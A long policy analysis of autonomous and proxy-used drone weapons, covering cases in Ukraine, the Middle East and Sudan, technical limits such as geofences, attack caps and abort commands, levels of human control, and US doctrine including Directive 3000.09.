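Iran's supply of Shahed drones to Russia is well established. Wreckage appeared in Ukraine in September 2022, and in November Iran stopped denying the transfers and admitted sending some drones, though it claimed to have done so before the invasion. Ukraine's allies responded with sanctions on Iran rather than force. Russia is not Iran's proxy, but the case shows how a maker can lose control of a design. Russia now builds its own version, the Geran-2, and Ukrainian officials reported in 2025 that some had cameras and Nvidia computers. If those drones select targets, Russia has added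 autonomy that Iran left out of the original design.

Armed groups allied with Iran provide better evidence about sponsors. On 14 September 2019, drones and cruise missiles struck Saudi oil facilities. The Houthis claimed the attack, but the United States and Saudi Arabia blamed Iran, which denied it. UN investigators later concluded that the Houthis had not launched it. Neither Saudi Arabia nor the United States bombed Iran in reply. A proxy can evidently help its sponsor by claiming an attack it did not make.

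On 28 January 2024 a drone killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan. The United States blamed militias backed by Iran, and Iran denied ordering the attack. Five days later American aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, including sites that Iran's Revolutionary Guards used, but none in Iran. The militia most suspected of the attack had already announced a pause in its attacks, reportedly at Iran's urging. If Iran did urge the pause, it could restrain its ally, but did so only after the deaths. A drone needs only coordinates to hit a base, so the case provides little evidence about autonomous targeting.

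### Sudan

In Sudan's civil war, which began in April 2023, both sides, the army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces (RSF), use foreign drones. *Foreign support, drones fuel Sudan war and possible war crimes* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission found grounds to believe that a network including people and companies in the UAE had supplied the RSF with weapons, training and foreign personnel. The UAE denies backing the RSF. The mission also found that the army's foreign-supplied drones and loitering munitions had struck civilian sites, including a market in Blue Nile State.

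The mission's evidence shows more clearly that weapons came from abroad than who sent each one. According to Sudan Tribune's *Foreign support, deadly drone strikes in Sudan war* (2026), equipment in RSF areas matched systems that other countries had exported to the UAE, and wreckage from the army's strikes contained parts consistent with Turkish Akinci drones. Other weapons are harder to trace. TimesLIVE's *Long-range 'kamikaze' drones near RSF base could worsen Sudan conflict* (2025) reported that satellite images from 6 May 2025 showed 13 long-range attack drones near an RSF base, but that experts could not confirm who made them. Human Rights Watch (2024) could not establish whether fighters had bought the equipment it examined, received it from a state or captured it from the enemy.

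No reliable source shows that any of these weapons chose its own targets, and there is some evidence that people operated many of them. The United Nations says that up to 2,000 former Colombian soldiers came as contractors and were directly involved in operating combat drones and other weapons alongside RSF units. Witnesses told the UN mission that some had trained in the UAE. Contractors complicate the division of control between sponsor and militia, because the operator may be a foreigner whom neither formally commands.

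Drones have made Sudan's war deadlier. ACLED, a conflict-data group, counted at least 2,670 drone deaths in 2025, 600% more than in 2024 (The Independent's *Drones are making Sudan's war even deadlier for civilians* (2026)). Attacks rose by only 81%, so deaths per attack nearly quadrupled. Larger weapons or more crowded targets could explain that last increase without any autonomy. The war has also damaged relations between states. In May 2025, after drones hit Port Sudan, Sudan's army-led government blamed the UAE and cut diplomatic ties.

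### Do proxies contain a war or widen it?

Using proxies can arguably limit escalation between states because it keeps the sponsors' own forces apart. Turkey and Russia armed opposing sides in Libya without going to war with each other, and the foreign backers of the warring sides in Sudan have not fought one another either. Deniability can also help by giving a rival an excuse not to retaliate.

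The separation is never complete, though. In June 2020, three Turkish frigates blocked a European naval mission from inspecting a Libya-bound ship that turned out to be carrying military cargo for Turkey's allies. Containment is also a benefit only if the sponsors would otherwise have fought each other directly. If they would have stayed out, cheap and deniable weapons have drawn them in. The Forge treats a proxy war as a form of escalation because it widens a conflict's scope.

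Proxies can also widen a war by attacking targets their sponsor wanted left alone. If a state arms five groups, and each has a 10% chance per year of making an attack the sponsor would have forbidden, the chance of at least one such attack in a year is 41%. With autonomous weapons, even a proxy that intends to obey can cause one, as in the border example.

The other danger is that the victim of an attack blames the wrong party. Investigators can sometimes use radio signals to find a drone's remote operator, but they can't trace a drone with no radio link this way. The victim then has to judge from wreckage, which may show who made the drone but not who launched it. A sponsor could also blame both the militia and the drone itself, and this claim would be hard to disprove.

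The record fits containment somewhat better on the question of whether sponsors go to war with each other. The United States did not strike Iran itself in early 2024, even after the deaths in Jordan. But people chose the weapons' targets in most of these cases. Sponsors also armed their allies more heavily, with terrible results for the people living where the proxies fight.

### Conditions on a transferred weapon

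Exporting states usually ask a buyer to state where it will use a weapon and promise not to pass it on. UN investigators nevertheless traced British-made equipment sold to the UAE, including parts of targeting systems for small arms, to RSF positions, according to allAfrica's *UN Accuses UAE of Funnelling British-Made Arms to Militias*. One company told journalists that none of its military sales had listed Sudan as the destination (Middle East Eye). That may be true, but it is no safeguard, because a buyer that plans to arm a proxy won't declare the real destination. End-use promises work better against careless buyers than against determined sponsors, unless the exporter refuses to sell when there is a clear risk of diversion.

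A sponsor could enforce conditions technically instead of relying on the ally's word, for example by locking a weapon so that it works only in a certain area. The United States reportedly did something similar when it altered the rocket launchers it gave Ukraine in 2022 so that they could not fire the longest-range US missiles. Such a lock would have prevented the border attack in the example. The lock fails if false navigation signals mislead the weapon or if the ally's engineers remove it, and somebody has to update it when the front moves.

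Software keys that expire would help when a weapon changes hands. In May 2020 Tripoli's forces captured one of Haftar's Pantsir air defence systems, and an armed group took it to the town of Zuwarah. The system was moved to Tripoli only after negotiations, and Turkish forces guarded it there so that nobody would use it by accident. If the system had needed a software key, the armed group could not have used it as a weapon once the key expired.

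If a sponsor issues keys that last 30 days and stops renewing them at a random moment, the weapons keep working for another 15 days on average, in which time a militia launching ten a day could use 150 more. One-day keys would cut that to five weapons, but a day of jamming could then disarm the ally in the middle of a battle. Allies will dislike expiring keys and may buy from a less strict supplier or copy the design, as Russia did with the Shahed.

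Logs could settle disputes like the one over the Kargu-2. A munition destroys itself, so the useful record would be in the launch controller on the ground, which could store the mode, search area and target types for each launch. This record would show whether the operator had chosen autonomous attack, though not what the drone's camera saw. The difficulty is political, because a sponsor that values deniability will not want the evidence to exist. Exporting states would therefore have to demand it.

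### Would a veto make the sponsor responsible?

A sponsor could go further and keep a remote veto over each attack, but this would increase its risk of being held legally responsible for its proxy's violations. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that arming, training and financing the Contras, a Nicaraguan rebel force, did not make the United States responsible for every violation they committed. Responsibility required effective control of the operations in which the violations occurred. A sponsor whose officer must approve each attack comes much closer to meeting that test.

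If the officer can only stop attacks, the question is harder, because the sponsor's fault would be a failure to act. But a state's duties can grow with its influence. In 2007 the same court found that Serbia had not committed the genocide at Srebrenica but had breached its duty to prevent it, partly because of its influence over the Bosnian Serb forces. A state that could have switched off a weapon during a massacre would struggle to argue that it had no influence.

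Suppliers seem to understand that helping with an attack can implicate them in it. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX runs the Starlink satellite network, said in 2023 that he had refused to activate the network near Sevastopol for a Ukrainian attack because doing so would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war.

A sponsor that avoids holding a veto over strikes is still responsible for its decision to supply the weapon. The UN fact-finding mission on Sudan stressed that international law binds others besides the warring parties (JURIST's *UN Fact-Finding Mission warns foreign support is fueling Sudan’s war* (2026)). A veto can make a sponsor responsible for strikes it does not meaningfully control, if an officer in a distant capital has only 15 seconds of blurred video to judge by. If the enemy learns that the sponsor approves every strike, it has more reason to treat each one as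 the sponsor's own.

For short-range munitions, fixed limits and expiring keys are probably the better choice, because they constrain the ally without involving the sponsor in hundreds of hurried decisions. That may not hold for a weapon that can reach a third country. The drones near the RSF base had an estimated range of about 2,000 km, and one attack at that distance could bring another state into the war. The flight would also take hours, so the sponsor would have time to call off the attack if the communications link held.

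## Building control into the weapon

Fixed limits can also help an army control its own weapons when jamming or a fast attack leaves operators unable to intervene. But a limit that prevents a mistaken attack can also prevent one the army needs. A limit's value depends on which failure it addresses and how much it reduces the army's fighting power.

### Limits on area, time, targets and number of attacks

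CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), which Robert Work wrote after leaving the Pentagon, describes a weapon that the United States gave up because of this trade-off. The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS) was a flying munition designed to hunt mobile missile launchers. It could fly up to 70 miles, search 62 square miles and attack anything that matched its stored targets. It did well in tests, but Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they feared it would hit the wrong targets, especially when it searched larger areas or flew longer missions. A data link to an operator could have solved the problem, but it would have cost more and created new vulnerabilities.

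A rough estimate shows why area and time matter:

expected mistaken attacks = *m* × (*N* + *r* × *t*)

Here *N* is the number of civilian vehicles in the area at the start, *r* is the number that arrive each minute, *t* is the length of the search in minutes, and *m* is the chance that the software mistakes a given civilian vehicle for a target. With 40 vehicles at the start, two arrivals a minute and a 30-minute search, the weapons encounter 100 civilian vehicles. If *m* is 1%, they make one mistaken attack on average. A ten-minute search reduces the average to 0.6, and a smaller area lowers both *N* and *r*.

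A cap on the number of attacks is most useful when the software is wrong in a way nobody foresaw. If fog raised *m* to 50%, the same search could produce 50 mistaken attacks, but a cap of six would limit it to six. In a mass attack, however, the weapons can reach the cap while real targets are still coming.

Limits on target type work best where few civilian objects resemble the target. CAPTOR, an American mine fielded in 1979, was anchored in deep water and released a torpedo when it detected the sound of a hostile submarine. It did not attack surface ships, and friendly submarine crews knew where the mines were, so CNAS considers the risk of a mistaken attack extremely low. Few places on land are so free of civilians. Boulanin and colleagues suggest also giving a weapon a no-strike list of places such as schools and hospitals, but such a list works only if its information is current. A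 list drawn up when the school in Minab was still part of a military base would not have protected it.

### Losing the link and calling off an attack

The best response to a lost link may change during the flight. On the way to the target area, little is lost if the drone returns. Once the drone has reached the area, its design can let it finish an attack that an operator approved seconds before the link failed, but make it hold fire if the approval is older or there is none.

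The Pentagon's 2012 directive, as quoted by CNAS, required a weapon to complete its attacks in the time its commander intended. If it couldn't, it had to stop or ask an operator before continuing. A weapon that can't ask because its communications are jammed has to stop, which helps the side doing the jamming.

An abort command has to work when the operator and the network are busiest. If an operator cancels 12 drones one at a time and each takes five seconds, the last order goes out after a minute. A single command to the whole group takes five seconds, and engineers can reserve radio capacity so that video traffic does not delay it. Boulanin and colleagues report that the delay between a user's decision and the weapon's response can range from milliseconds to minutes. At 100 km per hour, a drone covers 56 metres during a two-second delay, so an abort sent in the last moments may arrive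 too late. The drones must also check that the command is genuine, which adds equipment that can fail. Even a perfect abort command would have helped little on the Gettysburg, because the order came late.

Close supervision also takes many people. CNAS describes a bomb that releases 40 small munitions over a group of vehicles, each of which picks an armoured vehicle and strikes within seconds. Assigning a separate person to control each munition would take 40 operators. A stricter formula by the researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, which Boulanin and colleagues cite, requires one person per vehicle, one per payload and a safety officer, or 25 people for 12 armed drones. Few armies would accept such staffing. A group-wide abort needs far fewer people, but they supervise the group as a whole and may miss a single bad attack.

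### Pauses and changes of mode

A cap can also stop a runaway exchange if the software has to pause until a person renews its authority. In the earlier border example, state B launches two interceptors, state A responds with three, and B then launches four or five more. If B's software may launch only six before renewal, it stops after its second round of launches. With 20 seconds between responses, B stops 40 seconds after its first launch, well before people could have understood the exchange.

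A cap on launches is dangerous if A's three drones are the start of a real attack by 30, because once B reaches the cap it can launch nothing more until somebody renews the authority. A limit on pace, such as one launch a minute, lets B keep up some defence while people work out what is happening. The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 covers the number of attacks but not their pace. The closest real evidence on pauses is the trading pause during the 2010 market crash. A ship with a missile 18 seconds away has no time for a pause, so its crew would need a cap higher than any likely raid, or no cap.

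Adjustable modes can limit the time a weapon spends under loose control. CNAS notes that Patriot and Aegis can quickly return from automatic operation to human control, which matters when friendly aircraft are nearby. For example, a battery that switched to automatic mode for ten minutes after each of nine missile warnings in a month would spend 90 minutes in that mode, or about 0.2% of the time.

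It makes sense to let software tighten human control by itself but require a person to loosen it, and to have the looser mode expire. The warning that prompts the looser mode should also come from a different sensor than the one that identifies targets. If a radar mistakes a jet for a missile and its warning also switches the battery to automatic fire, the mistake becomes more dangerous. The drawback of these limits is a slower response when a real raid arrives without warning.

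### Displays, records and tests

A display that reads "armoured vehicle, 95%" may encourage an operator to trust the software too much. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, points out that this figure measures how well an object fits the software's model, and the model may be wrong about the world. In fog, or when the object is a decoy, the software can be 95% confident and mistaken. With a range, such as 60–95%, the operator can see how uncertain the estimate is. But research that Devitt cites suggests that people may delay a decision when they see uncertainty, although training beforehand can make them faster. If showing the range adds five seconds to a decision, a crew with an 18-second window loses more than a quarter of it.

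Logs of the weapon's mode, the operator's display and each authorisation help investigators find out whether the software, the display or a person failed, so that the same fault does not cause another attack. They cannot stop the attack they record, and a rival may not believe a log that the other side kept. A captured log can also reveal as much as a captured computer.

Good test results can also mislead. If a weapon makes no mistakes in 3,000 independent trials, its error rate is below about one in 1,000 at the 95% confidence level, but only under the conditions of those trials. An enemy will change those conditions. *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2021) mentions image software that mistook school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles in deliberately difficult tests. Testing should therefore include a team that plays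 the enemy, studies the weapon and changes its tactics between rounds. At 100 trials a day, 3,000 trials take a month. If engineers update the software every two weeks, they will replace each version before its trials are finished.

### Controls on the weapon, its surroundings and its use

No single measure covers every failure, so designers and commanders have to combine them. Boulanin and colleagues sort the measures into controls on the weapon, controls on its environment and controls through human-machine interaction. A user must be reasonably certain what the weapon will do where it is used, and must exercise judgement and intent over the use of force. The right combination depends on the weapon, the environment and the user's abilities. At a workshop in Stockholm in 2019, experts tried the approach on fictional weapons on land, at sea and in the air, and found that no single combination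 would probably suit every case.

One kind of control can make up for another. If an operator cannot watch a weapon, the weapon should search a smaller area for less time and attack fewer types of target. If civilians might enter the area, the military can set up barriers and warnings, or a person can supervise the weapon throughout. These substitutes do not always work. Armies used signs and fences to keep people away from minefields, but these did too little to protect civilians, and a 1997 treaty banned anti-personnel mines.

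In a war between states, an enemy can weaken two of these controls at once. It can jam the link that supervision needs, and if it holds the ground where the weapon searches, the weapon's users cannot keep civilians out. That leaves only limits on the weapon itself, and Boulanin and colleagues doubt that these alone can ensure lawful attacks in most combat. Their framework would therefore exclude many weapons meant for jammed battlefields, although it might allow one that attacks only warships in an empty stretch of sea. The framework does not define "reasonable certainty", so two careful commanders could disagree about the same attack.

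### A required level of control for each use

Amoroso and Tamburrini, who also co-wrote the paper on inherent and induced shortages of time, want states to settle more of these questions in advance. They describe five levels of control.

| Level | Division of work |
|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack |
| 2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses among them |
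| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve the attack |
| 4 | Software selects and attacks, but a person can stop it |
| 5 | Software selects and attacks with no human involvement after activation |

Every weapon would need level 1 or 2 unless states agreed on an exception. Each exception would be an if-then rule about what the weapon does, where it operates and how it works. Level 4 may be acceptable for a weapon that only defends against objects such as missiles, in surroundings that are orderly enough. Level 3 may be enough if people chose the targets during planning and only need to confirm that nothing important has changed. It may also be enough for attacks on people or crewed vehicles where there are no civilians, such as on the high seas or in a desert. Weapons that loiter, learn or work in a swarm are harder to predict, which is a reason to insist on level 1 or 2.

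Amoroso and Tamburrini reject level 5 unless the limits on space and time are so tight that a person has in effect chosen the target. They count it as level 1 when an operator fires several missiles at a particular line of tanks and the missiles divide the tanks among themselves. But if the operator gives a British Brimstone missile a box on the map to search, the missile chooses the target. The original Brimstone worked only in an autonomous mode that did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force had it modified to let a person select targets with a laser.

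A new kind of weapon starts at the strict levels by default, so the burden falls on states that want less human control. The default also ties the pace of most attacks to human reactions. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that keeping people and weapons in contact, even under the exceptions, would protect against runaway exchanges. However, levels 3 and 4 need a working link until late in the attack, which is hard to guarantee near Taiwan or the front in Ukraine.

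CNAS, by contrast, would let a weapon finish a lawful attack within set bounds once a person has deliberately started it, requiring supervision only where circumstances call for it. It warns that a blanket requirement for supervision could lead commanders to use less precise, unguided weapons. But in its example of the 40 small munitions, a person has already selected the group of vehicles, so Amoroso and Tamburrini would probably accept that attack too. The disagreement is about weapons that search a large area, such as LOCAAS. The Pentagon's decision not to field LOCAAS is a point in favour of the stricter rule.

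### Instructions recorded before an operation

Some attacks will still happen too fast, too slowly or too far away for anyone to supervise. For these, Devitt proposes "advance control directives", modelled on the documents in which patients record what treatment they want if they can no longer decide. A commander would approve a directive before the operation and take responsibility for what the weapon did under it.

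Most of the work would be preparation. The commander, legal advisers, engineers and other experts would practise the mission in simulation at a speed people can follow. For example, they would slow down a cyber defence to examine each decision, and speed up an undersea patrol so that they stayed focused. They would then decide what the weapon may and must not do in each situation.

The directive would describe the weapon's abilities and weaknesses, the expected terrain and weather, the permitted missions, the legal obligations, and the commander's goals and attitude to risk. It would also state who is responsible for each function, what safety procedures apply, how to handle a damaged weapon, and what records to keep. During the mission, the weapon's software would compare the sensor data with the scenarios in the directive and follow the matching instructions. When communications resumed,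 the weapon would send its records to the commander.

Having to sign the document should make it much harder for a commander to say afterwards that nobody was responsible. But signing could become a formality. An officer who signs a hundred pages written by a contractor may have less control over the weapon than one who confines it to a small area on a map. Devitt accepts that a commander who received only partial information could not take full moral responsibility.

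### Can earlier instructions fit a changed battlefield?

The Prussian field marshal Helmuth von Moltke wrote that no plan of operations extends with any certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. Devitt quotes him and cites the battle of Goose Green in the 1982 Falklands War, in which a detailed, phased plan nearly led British forces to disaster. Many medical studies have also found that patients' directives do not improve the outcomes that matter, partly because decisions near the end of life change rapidly with the patient's condition.

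Devitt replies that, unlike a patient, an autonomous weapon can be limited to a few functions and cannot change its mind. Limiting its functions is a good point, but its inability to change its mind is less reassuring, because a machine that keeps following an outdated order can do more harm than a soldier who questions it.

The objection is strongest against instructions about what to attack, because nobody can list every situation in which a lorry is a lawful target. But a commander can list the assumptions behind an attack, for example that friendly troops are south of a river, and have the weapon hold fire if its sensors detect that one is no longer true. Sensors cannot detect some changes, such as a ceasefire agreed between two governments, so the weapon also needs a time limit.

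Suppose there is a 10% chance each hour that something makes the written instructions wrong. The chance that they are still right is 95% after 30 minutes and 39% after nine hours, the longest that the newer Harpy can search according to Amoroso and Tamburrini. On these assumptions, written instructions can reasonably control a weapon for minutes in a well-known place, but they are a poor substitute for an operator over a whole day. They may be the only human control available against a missile that arrives in seconds.

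### Twelve drones guarding a bridge

An army guards a bridge with 12 drones, each of which can make one attack. For 30 minutes, they may attack armoured vehicles within 10 km of the bridge, making up to six attacks in total before an operator has to renew their authority. The army has moved its own vehicles out of the zone. In this example, two attacks in three succeed.

Five minutes after launch, 20 enemy vehicles enter the zone at 36 km per hour, about 17 minutes from the bridge. The group makes six attacks, destroys four vehicles and reaches its cap. The operator takes a minute to check the video and renew the group's authority, while the column advances 600 metres. The other six drones destroy four more vehicles, and the remaining 12 reach the bridge. If the first six targets had been tractors, the operator could have held back the other six drones, but the cap would not have prevented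 the first six attacks.

Stricter control would also add little delay here if the link works. The vehicles have crews, so Amoroso and Tamburrini would require a person to choose each target, or at least to approve each attack if there were no civilians in the zone. Twelve decisions at ten seconds each would take two of the 17 minutes available.

If the enemy jams the link just before the column arrives, nobody can renew the authority or stop an attack. The result then depends on the rule the army chose before launch.

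| Rule when the link fails | Vehicles that reach the bridge | Most mistaken attacks possible |
|---|---|---|
| Stop attacking | 20 | 0 |
| Continue up to the cap of six | 16 | 6 |
| Ignore the cap | 12 | 12 |

The cap now prevents the army from destroying four more enemy vehicles, and the army may lose the bridge as a result. The drones may also be unable to contact each other, and then none of them can count the group's attacks. The army can solve this by authorizing six specific drones before launch to make one attack each. But if the enemy shoots down half the drones at random, on average only three of the authorized drones will remain.

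Jamming can weaken the 10 km limit too, though it does not affect the time limit. If a drone's possible position error grows by 300 metres a minute, as in the earlier example of a side wind, its software can shrink the radius of the permitted zone at the same rate. After ten minutes, the drone may attack only within 7 km of the bridge, which keeps it inside the original boundary but roughly halves the area it defends.

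Suppose that no column has arrived, the group has used none of its six attacks, and the two governments announce an immediate ceasefire 20 minutes after launch. If the operator hears the news and the link works, the operator can stop every drone with one command, except any that are about to hit. If the news takes 15 minutes to reach the operator, the group can still attack for ten minutes after the ceasefire, until its authority expires. An operator who has not heard about the ceasefire might also renew that authority, so renewal should require confirmation from a headquarters that would know about it, although this makes every renewal slower.

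If the link is jammed, the drones could make up to six attacks in those ten minutes, possibly on crews who are withdrawing because of the ceasefire. The limit on target type would protect ambulances and supply lorries, but not retreating tanks. The zone limit would protect vehicles that had already left the zone, and the time limit would prevent any attack after the half hour. None of these limits would prevent accidental escalation if the other government took the attacks for a deliberate breach. The governments could avoid most of the risk by announcing the ceasefire at least 30 minutes before it begins and launching or renewing nothing in the meantime.

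The evidence for most of these measures comes from past failures and simple calculations. Little of it comes from trials that compared weapons with and without the measures.

| Measure | Failure addressed | Military cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on area and time | Mistaken attacks during a long search; outdated orders | Targets escape by leaving or waiting | The Pentagon rejected LOCAAS over this risk (CNAS) |
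| Limits on target type | Attacks on civilian objects | The weapon ignores unlisted threats | CAPTOR's design (CNAS); weaker on land |
| Cap on attacks | Repeated errors that nobody foresaw | Defence stops early in a mass attack | Calculation only; the GGE on LAWS draft includes it |
| Holding fire when the link fails | Attacks that nobody can stop | Jamming protects the enemy | Ukraine shows how common jamming is, but not which rule works best |
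| Group-wide abort | Orders that arrive too late | Extra equipment and reserved radio capacity | The Gettysburg shows that people must also recognise the mistake |
| Limit on pace, or a pause for renewal | Runaway exchanges | Slower defence against a real raid | A simple model and the 2010 trading pause |
| Adjustable modes | Automatic fire when the threat is low | Slow response to a surprise attack | The 2003 Patriot shootdowns |
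| Displays that show uncertainty | Automation bias | Slower decisions | Decision research (Devitt) |
| Logs | Faults that investigators cannot trace | Captured logs reveal information | The unresolved dispute over the Kargu-2 |
| Tests against an adaptive enemy | Errors that ordinary tests miss | Delays to each software update | Errors by image software (Amoroso and Tamburrini) |
| Advance control directives | Attacks for which nobody prepared or takes responsibility | Long preparation; less flexibility | No field test; medical directives often fail (Devitt) |

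## Military doctrine and agreements between states

A commander can change most of a weapon's limits with an order, so it matters who may loosen them and when. A government can set rules on this for its own forces, and it can also agree with a rival on how their forces behave near each other. It helps to judge any such rule by whether other states can see if a government is complying, whether it works within seconds or only over days, and whether it would survive the start of a war.

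### The American directive

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023, sets the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment." In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the US government explained that no single level suits every situation, and that judgment means human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, not manual control of it.

Officials do not always describe the policy this way. One told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". Robert Work correctly writes in his principles for CNAS that the directive does not require a person to be in or on the loop. The official's statement is true only if "in the loop" includes having switched the weapon on, in which case the phrase covers both a Phalanx that fires automatically and one that waits for approval.

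American allies use similarly flexible language. Britain requires "appropriate human oversight" and NATO requires "appropriate levels of judgment and care", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website.

The directive sets a firmer rule for lost communications. An uncrewed semi-autonomous weapon, which attacks only targets a person has selected, must not start selecting its own targets if it loses its communications link. A semi-autonomous American drone whose link is jammed may finish attacking a lorry its operator selected but may not look for another. The rule does not apply to weapons the Pentagon has approved as autonomous.

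For that approval, three senior officials review a weapon before development, and three review it again before the armed forces field it. The 2023 text exempts several kinds of weapon:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- supervised weapons that defend a base or crewed ship against sudden or massed attacks and do not target people, such as the Phalanx;
- supervised weapons that protect deployed drones and uncrewed vessels by attacking equipment;
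- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

A munition that searches a wide area for missile launchers, as LOCAAS did, would need the review. An approved weapon needs a new review if its software, targets or surroundings change enough to undermine the first one, but the Pentagon itself decides whether they have.

Outsiders can see little of the Pentagon's review process. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet had to go through it. Either nobody had proposed a weapon autonomous and lethal enough to require review, or officials had waived the requirement. DefenseScoop (2023) found that the Pentagon still said little about its reviews after the policy update. The deputy secretary can waive most of the process "in cases of urgent military need", which could happen in the first week of a war, when commanders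 will have many urgent needs.

### The revision ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to issue it and required yearly reviews afterwards. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new text.

The memorandum could support either a looser or a stricter directive. It criticizes "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations and calls for faster adoption of AI. But it also requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as being able to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". Taken literally, that would rule out a munition that nobody can contact after launch, which the 2023 directive allows. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a hurried revision. Gallego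 (2026) asked how the Pentagon would protect troops and allies if the new text sped up fielding, shortened testing or left commanders less room for judgment. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that Congress has also been working on its own rules.

Changing the directive's definition could matter more than changing its wording on judgment. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that people still apply the definition to the drone or munition and overlook the software that chooses its targets. For example, software might pick out a lorry from several video feeds and send its position to a missile, which then flies to those coordinates. Together they select and attack a target without a person, though neither looks like an autonomous weapon by itself. CSIS wants the definition to cover such software. The international wording of September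 2026 arguably covers it already, because it includes combinations of weapons and components. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, also favours updating the American definitions over replacing them.

The reviewers may soon have far more weapons to review. According to CSIS, the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group started in late 2025 with $225 million, and the budget request for 2027 was about $54 billion, 240 times as much. In October Hegseth proposed a command for autonomous warfare, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the first steps towards setting it up. A procedure in which senior officials examine each weapon twice suits rare exceptions. At the new scale, it could easily become a formality or cause such delays that officials would want to waive it.

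### Loosening control by order

The directive governs which weapons the armed forces acquire. In the field, rules of engagement set when, where and against whom they may use force. Air defenders also work under one of three firing states, which a commander can change by radio. The last column is for a case in which a radar shows two hostile aircraft, five friendly ones and three unidentified ones.

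| Firing state | What the crew may fire at | Permitted targets out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | Only what attacks them, or what a commander orders them to hit | 0, unless one attacks |
| Tight | Only aircraft they have identified as hostile | 2 |
| Free | Anything they have not identified as friendly | 5 |

If two of three unidentified aircraft are friendly jets with broken transponders, changing the order from "weapons tight" to "weapons free" adds one enemy and two friendly aircraft to the permitted targets. A commander may accept that in a massed raid, when stopping to identify everything could mean losing the base. The order can also be narrower, for example free for ballistic missiles but tight for aircraft, or free only in a corridor that friendly pilots know to avoid.

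A commander can restore control in the same way, which makes firing states more flexible than a permanent rule. But messages can be lost. A battery that misses the order to go free fires too little, while one that misses the order to return to tight keeps firing at unidentified aircraft after the raid has ended. Orders can also arrive late. If an order passes through four levels of command and takes 30 seconds at each, it arrives after two minutes, and a jet flying at 250 metres per second covers 30 km in that time. This delay is another reason for looser permissions to expire automatically.

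Air defense crews under a "weapons hold" order may still fire in self-defense. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 thought a missile was coming at them, so a weapons hold order would probably not have saved the jet.

American rules also allow self-defence against hostile intent, before the other side has fired. In April 2016 Russian attack jets flew within about nine metres of the destroyer USS Donald Cook in the Baltic. The ship's captain did not fire, though Secretary of State John Kerry said the rules of engagement would have permitted the ship to shoot them down. A captain can choose not to fire when the rules permit it, but software set to the same rule fires at every object that meets it. Rules of engagement written for people are therefore too loose to program into a weapon unchanged, particularly in peacetime, when rivals often harass each other but rarely mean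 to attack.

### Work's seven principles

Work thinks the directive is too vague about how forces should use these weapons in combat. The seven principles he published through CNAS are, in short:

1. A responsible human chain of command directs every use of the weapon and sets its objectives, rules of engagement and limits.
2. Only people may decide to start a sequence of actions that could kill someone, including switching on an autonomous weapon.
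3. People cannot transfer their legal responsibility to a machine.
4. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon must know enough about its performance, the target and the surroundings to judge whether the attack is lawful.
5. Once a person has started the attack, the weapon may complete it alone within authorised bounds.
6. A deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack satisfies the standard of human judgment, so supervision during the attack is optional.
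7. Commanders must act on evidence that a weapon is misbehaving, and must investigate any unintended attack on noncombatants.

The requirement for knowledge is the most demanding of these. An officer who sends a weapon to search an area last photographed a week ago would struggle to meet it. If commanders took the requirement seriously, it would achieve much of what supervision is meant to achieve, because it would keep them from launching weapons into places they know little about.

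The principles mainly concern lawful attacks and civilian deaths, and barely address escalation. If an American weapon mistakenly sank a Chinese warship in a crisis, the dead would be sailors, not civilians, so the duty to investigate might not apply. Yet that mistake is far more likely to start a war than most mistaken attacks on a lorry. To fix this, Work could extend the duty to any unintended attack on another state's forces. An investigation would also help the government explain what happened, but it would probably take weeks, and the rival may have to decide how to respond within hours.

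### Autonomy only for defence against machines

A stricter doctrine would allow full autonomy only for defence against other machines. In 2006 John Canning, an engineer at a US Navy weapons laboratory, suggested that machines should target only other machines and leave the targeting of people to humans. If his proposal were also limited to defence, a ship could fire automatically at incoming missiles and interceptor drones could guard a power station, but a munition could not search for lorries.

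The rule could help keep crises stable. Lin-Greenberg's wargames suggest that leaders retaliate less when nobody dies, so a mistake that destroys only a drone should be easier to contain. But the rule protects people only if the weapon can tell a crewed aircraft from an uncrewed one. The Patriot's software had classified the crewed Tornado as a missile, so under the rule the attack would have qualified as defence against a machine.

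States also struggle to tell defence from preparation for an attack. An army that plans to invade moves its air defences forward to protect its troops. Interceptors with a range of 30 km cannot reach across the border from 30 km behind it, but from 5 km behind it they can reach 25 km into the neighbour's airspace and shoot down the drones that would have shown an invasion force gathering. The neighbour can see that the interceptors have moved but not why. The autonomous missile defences on the allied ships in RAND's wargame could only stop incoming weapons, but they would have made it safer for the fleet to strike first.

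A government can make its defensive purpose more believable by using weapons with features that a rival can observe, such as short range and a fixed position beside the base or ship they protect. The Phalanx has both features, which long-range interceptors on lorries lack.

### The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement

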